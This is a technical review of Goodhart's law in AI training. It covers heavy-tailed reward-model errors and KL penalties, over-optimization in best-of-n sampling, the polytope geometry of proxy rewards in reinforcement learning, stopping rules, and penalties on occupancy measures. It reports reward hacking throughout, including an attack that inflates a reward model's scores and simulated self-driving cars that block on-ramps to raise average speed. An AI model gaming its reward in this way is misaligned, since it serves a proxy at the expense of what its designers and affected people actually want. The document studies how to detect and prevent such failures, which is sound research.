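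The correlation between the proxy and the goal G is a poor warning sign here, because it can fall while the average G rises. If the error is independent of G and has a quarter of its variance, the correlation is 0.89 overall but only 0.35 among the top one in a million by proxy score. The average G is 1.6 standard deviations above its mean in the top 10% and 4.4 above it in the top one in a million.

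Majka and El-Mhamdi give a strong case in which the goal is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when the goal is small. As the passing score rises, the average goal among survivors falls toward 0, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the relationship between error and goal can matter more than how heavy the tail is. In their formula, with the error's scale set to 1 and a passing score of 10, the average is about 0.01 if the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², but 0.001 if the probability is 1/x³.

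### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers use the KL penalty to keep a language model's outputs where its reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty doesn't work if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed.

Suppose that the proxy score of the starting model's answers exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and that a modified model gives such answers with probability 10/t but is otherwise unchanged. At t = 1,000, the change affects 1% of answers, raises the average proxy score by about 15, and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 from the starting model. At t = 1,000,000, it affects one answer in 100,000 and raises the average by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003. The divergence is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the extreme answers become more likely. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows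 more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would produce a divergence of about 5,000 at t = 1,000, and more at higher t.

Under heavy-tailed error, there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy score and almost no KL divergence from the starting model. If the true goal is light-tailed, such a policy does no better on it than the starting model, because it gives nearly the same answers. "Catastrophic" here means that optimizing the proxy doesn't improve the true outcome, not that it does harm.

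Kwa and colleagues show that these policies exist but do not show that training finds them. They think the problem is likely when developers cap the divergence at a fixed level. A model that has found a few answers with extremely high scores can then raise its average score more easily by finding answers with even higher scores than by improving its other answers.

The penalty does work if the error and the true goal are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit. Loosening the penalty then raises the average true value without limit. Independence is hard to relax, as a counterexample in a footnote illustrates. The true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero everywhere and has light tails, but the highest scores nearly all come from the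 noisy middle band. (They give the limiting true value as 0. It should be 1, since selection still favors the top of the band.)

In 2024 they also measured the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, except Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.

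If those errors were also independent of the true goal, over-optimization shouldn't happen, but Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues suspect it happened because the errors depended on the true goal, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

Later work suggests that ordinary samples can miss the tails that matter. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack a reward model by choosing tokens directly, whether or not the output made sense. Under a KL penalty, the attack itself produced a heavy upper tail. The attacked reward model's scores kept rising, while a second reward model's scores rose and then fell.

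They recommend replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average, over the starting model's answers, of the squared ratio of new to old probability. The change with a KL divergence of 0.15 and then 0.0003 has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 11.5 and then 18.4, so the penalty no longer shrinks as the change moves further into the tail. They prove that a cap on Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward when the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. Power laws have heavier tails than this, but at order 2 the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar limit if the variance is finite.

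A limit on the proxy's gain doesn't guarantee any gain in the true goal, and the evidence for such a gain is experimental. Zhang and colleagues made a proxy heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and leveled off. However, they used the same penalty weight throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

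### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling can't shift probability to rare answers with large errors in the same way, because it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. It can still over-optimize as n grows.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. The paper's method for choosing n, HedgeTune, looks for that turning point in a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. But the example with the 10-point mistakes contradicts the theorem. Its average true reward rises to about 0.96 at n = 45, drops to about 0.70 near n = 1,800, and then climbs toward 1.

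Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that holds. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u of the proxy scores, where u runs from 0 to 1. The average true reward of the best of n is then

∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du,

and as n grows it can't turn more often than Q does. The weights move quickly to the top: at n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. A reward model can therefore rank answers well overall and still fail where best-of-n looks.

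They also prove that normally distributed errors can make the result worse than random selection. If the spread of the error depends on the true reward, then as n grows, the true reward of the selected answer tends toward the level where the spread is widest. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n ends up choosing the worst answers. This is the strong version of Goodhart's law as Sohl-Dickstein states it, and it does not require heavy-tailed errors.

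Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when the reversal comes for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose both groups have normal scores, with correct answers averaging μ_c and wrong ones μ_w, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher average but wrong ones the wider spread, the σ√(2 log n) rule for the best of n draws implies that the best wrong answer catches up at about

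n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²).

Beyond that point, accuracy falls toward zero. With averages 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000.

Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for a reversal seem common. They estimate n* without labels by fitting two normal curves to the scores and assuming that the curve with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. With the reward model that failed most often, stopping at the estimated n* improved accuracy on the data where accuracy would otherwise have fallen.

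Gui and colleagues found that top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, all six on a coding benchmark. Some of these failures were large. Using Starling-7B to pick the best of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random. The rarity of failures is compatible with a reversal at n = 3,000, which would not show up in that test because it had only 32 answers per prompt.

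In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) instead choose how cautious to be on each prompt based on the shape of its proxy scores. They call bounded scores heavy-tailed when many answers score near the maximum, which differs from the property Kwa and colleagues measured. Their method outperformed fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

The shape of the score distribution may not predict danger well in general, though. Gui and colleagues compared ways of predicting where a cap on n would help, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The true quality of the top-scoring answers achieved 0.98 and ordinary ranking accuracy achieved 0.97, but both require labeled answers. The spread of the upper tail of the scores, which can be measured without labels, achieved 0.36.

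## Proxy rewards in reinforcement learning

A proxy reward that omits nothing and has no rare large errors can still fail, because the agent is limited in what it can do. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens as an agent gradually changes its behavior to collect more reward.

### Policies as points in a polytope

The setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The agent starts in one of finitely many states and picks an action. The state and action determine the reward it receives and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected total of its discounted rewards.

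The occupancy measure η of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, again with a discount for later steps:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t).

The policy's value is the sum of η(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward. The value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure η, although it can be a complicated function of the policy's action probabilities.

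The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Its corners are the occupancy measures of policies that always take the same action in a given state. On each face, the agent never takes a particular action in a particular state, and the polytope ends there because an action's frequency can't be negative.

A reward function is then an arrow pointing in the direction in which value rises fastest. Karwowski and colleagues measure how much two reward functions differ by the angle between their arrows, after projecting both into the space of the polytope. The projection removes anything that adds the same amount to every policy's value. The angle is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

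### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Take a single state with three actions and γ = 0, so that the occupancy measure is just the probability of each action and the polytope is a triangle. The true rewards of the actions are (1, 0.5, −1.5) and the proxy rewards are (0.5, 1, −1.5), about 22 degrees apart. The agent starts with the uniform policy and follows the path of steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

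| Point on the path | Action probabilities | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge of the triangle | 4/9, 5/9, 0 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Proxy's maximum | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both reward functions give the third action a very low reward, so the agent improves at first mostly by taking it less often. At the edge, where the agent no longer takes the third action, it can increase the proxy reward only by replacing the first action with the second, which lowers the true reward.

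The same thing happens in larger polytopes. Away from the faces, the agent moves along the proxy's arrow, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it has to turn, and the new direction can lower the true reward only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's arrow and the perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are 22 and 11 degrees.

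This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the true rewards were (−0.07, 1.36, −1.29), they would also be 22 degrees from the proxy, but on the other side. The true reward would again be 0.72 at the edge and then rise to 1.36.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. The angle between the path and the direction of the proxy reward therefore never shrinks, and as it grows during optimization, the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

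### How often it happens in random environments

Karwowski and colleagues scale the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then define the drop as the peak minus the final value. (An earlier version of the paper, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), prints the subtraction in reverse.) In the example, the true reward falls by 0.22 out of a range of 2.5, a scaled drop of about 0.09. This counts as a drop even though the final true reward is higher than the initial one.

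They looked for drops in four kinds of small environment: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, trees, and random networks of 2 to 512 states. In each run, they drew two random reward functions and set a random share of the values to zero. One was the true reward, and they blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then raised the optimization pressure in steps, using two methods that gradually make the agent's choices less random. Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% had a drop.

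Most drops were probably small. In follow-up tests on random networks, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the drop as a function of γ. The fitted drop rises from 0.3% of the range, for an agent that optimizes only its next reward, to 1% for one that weights distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Proxies at larger angles produced larger drops, but the number of states made no significant difference.

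These experiments show that the true reward can rise and then fall without a neural network, a learned reward model or heavy-tailed error. They don't establish how often this happens in trained systems, because the 19.3% depends on which environments and reward functions the researchers sampled. Designers don't pick proxies by blending the true goal with random numbers. In comments on a blog post about the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one reader called random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption" and thought that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent through a polytope. The curves measured in language models are better evidence on that case, though they don't establish whether this geometry causes the rise and fall.

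### When to stop

Suppose the designer knows only that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues identifies the moves that could do harm. For any two policies A and B, some reward function within that angle ranks A above B if and only if

(J(B) − J(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R‖.

Here J is the value under the proxy, ‖η_B − η_A‖ is the distance between the two policies in the polytope, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's arrow. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. If the move from A to B makes an angle α with the proxy, its angle with the true reward can be as large as α + θ. If α + θ exceeds 90 degrees, the move may lower the true reward.

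Their stopping rule (Corollary 1) follows directly: stop at the first policy from which the next step would gain less than sin(θ) × ‖R‖ per unit of distance. Up to that point, no reward function within the angle θ has fallen. If the gain per unit of distance never increases, as in steepest ascent, then the rule also picks the policy on the path with the best worst case. (The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse the inequality. In the example it would halt before the first step.)

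In the example, ‖R‖ is 1.87 and sin(θ) is 0.37, so the threshold is 0.69. The agent gains 1.87 per unit of distance on the way to the edge but only 0.35 along it. Because 0.35 is below the threshold, the rule stops the agent at the edge, where the true reward peaks at 0.72.

Because the theorem covers any two policies, we can also use it to check whether Sohl-Dickstein's strong version, in which the outcome is worse than doing nothing, is possible. Let A be the uniform policy and B the policy that maximizes the proxy. The proxy gain per unit of distance between them is 1.22, which is below the threshold only if θ is more than about 41 degrees. With true rewards of (1.2, −0.1, −1.1), about 45 degrees from the proxy, the true reward rises from 0 under the uniform policy to 0.48, then falls to −0.1.

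Stopping can forgo true reward, because the agent has to stop whether or not that reward is about to fall. Stopping at the edge forgoes 0.22 if the proxy was right, and 0.64 if the true rewards are (−0.07, 1.36, −1.29).

With the exact angle as θ, the rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%. Karwowski and colleagues break it down by environment (the figures here are for one of the two training methods, and the other gave similar results):

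| Environment | Average reward lost | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with random rewards | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random network | 10% | 0.1% |

Four-fifths of the data points had no drop, so the rule often gave up reward without preventing one. That may be acceptable where a drop would be disastrous. Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a procedure that loses less reward. Each time training stops, the designer collects more information about the true reward, which shrinks θ and lets training continue. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the information can become arbitrarily accurate.

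The agent stops too early but stays safe if the designer's θ is too large. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the drop can be as large as with no stopping rule.

Another reader of the blog post objected that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true objective everywhere, maximizing the proxy achieves a true value within 2ε of the maximum. In the standard examples, such as bounties that led people to farm snakes, the proxy fails completely in some situations.

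Such a breakdown can happen even when the angle is small. Suppose an agent has a million actions, half worth 1 and half worth −1. The proxy values every action correctly except one of the bad ones, which it rates at 16. The angle between proxy and truth is then about 1 degree. Steepest ascent first raises the true reward from 0 to almost 1, as the agent drops the other bad actions, and then lowers it to −1 as the agent settles on the overrated one. The rule stops the agent at the peak if θ is correct, but lets it continue to −1 if θ is set to half a degree. The objection therefore applies mainly to the assumption that designers can know the angle, because a single unchecked action can make the angle larger than the θ they chose.

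### Why unhackable proxies are nearly always trivial

Designers wouldn't need a stopping rule if they had a proxy that never ranked two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such proxies exist. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the functions rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Ties don't count as disagreement, so a *trivial* reward function, which gives every policy the same value, is unhackable with any other.

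Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust some policy in the set slightly in every direction without leaving the set. Two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies in such a set identically unless one of them is trivial. In the polytope, if the arrows for two rewards point in different directions, some small move raises one reward and lowers the other. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, all states reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

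Restricting attention to policies whose value is within some small distance of the best possible doesn't help, because the set of such policies also contains an open set. The set of policies that are almost, but not completely, deterministic does too.

Finite sets of policies are different. For example, a robot might be able to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot cannot randomize over which rooms to clean. Any increase in the proxy is then at least 1, and the kitchen can reduce the true reward by at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it rates cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together.

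The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can randomize. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time has a true reward of 1.5, while cleaning only the attic has a true reward of 1. The proxy gives these policies 0.5 and 1 respectively, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues also state that every finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any two non-trivial reward functions rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for agents that have the right reward but plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.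 Restricting such an agent to a finite set of policies does not always avoid the impossibility.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a very weak warning. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, and training may never come near that pair. The wrong ranking may also be harmless, for example if one of the policies scores poorly at washing dishes but happens to solve climate change. In the random environments, every proxy at an angle above zero from the true reward was hackable, but only about a fifth of the data points showed a drop in true reward.

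### A penalty on occupancy measures

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, such as a model of typical human driving. This is a weaker requirement than ranking all policies correctly. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. This base policy is close to Sohl-Dickstein's baseline of having done nothing.

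They prove (Theorem 5.1) that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the agent's occupancy measure, normalized to sum to 1, has moved from the base policy's. It is the squared ratio of the agent's occupancy to the base policy's, averaged under the base policy, minus 1.

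The theorem holds if r is positive and the agent takes only actions that the base policy sometimes takes in the same state. It guarantees an improvement only if the right side is above zero, which Laidlaw and colleagues show can be hard to achieve. Even then, it guarantees only that the agent beats the base policy, not that the agent stops at the peak.

In the three-action example with the uniform policy as the base, r, the cosine of the angle, is 0.93. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.53 at the edge and at least 0.47 at the proxy's maximum. The actual gains are 0.72 at the edge and 0.5 at the maximum. An agent that maximizes the guaranteed gain ends up between these points, with a true reward of 0.66.

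Developers of language models usually penalize KL divergence between the probabilities of actions instead, which can fail under heavy-tailed error. Small changes in action can also add up over many steps to a large change in where the agent ends up. In a simulator of diabetes care, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to provide a general guarantee like theirs. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

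They tested the method in five environments (higher scores are better):

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

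Without a penalty, all five agents ended up worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, where the proxy was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely. These results provide the evidence for the strong version of Goodhart's law that Sohl-Dickstein's essay lacked. They don't show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose environments where they expected reward hacking.

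The penalized agents all beat the base policy, but sometimes only slightly. In the pandemic simulator, training on the true reward reached −2.65, far above −11.17. The table reports results for whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this guarantee is weak in the worst case. They instead train the agent against the least favorable true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound:

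true gain / σ_true ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

where g is the proxy gain divided by σ_proxy. In the three-action example, the new bound equals the actual gain both at the edge and at the proxy's maximum. Maximizing it leads to the edge, the same policy that the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues selects. In experiments across five environments, their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with the earlier method.

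Both methods need a value for r, which depends on the unknown true reward. If the designer's estimate of r is too high, the guarantee no longer holds.
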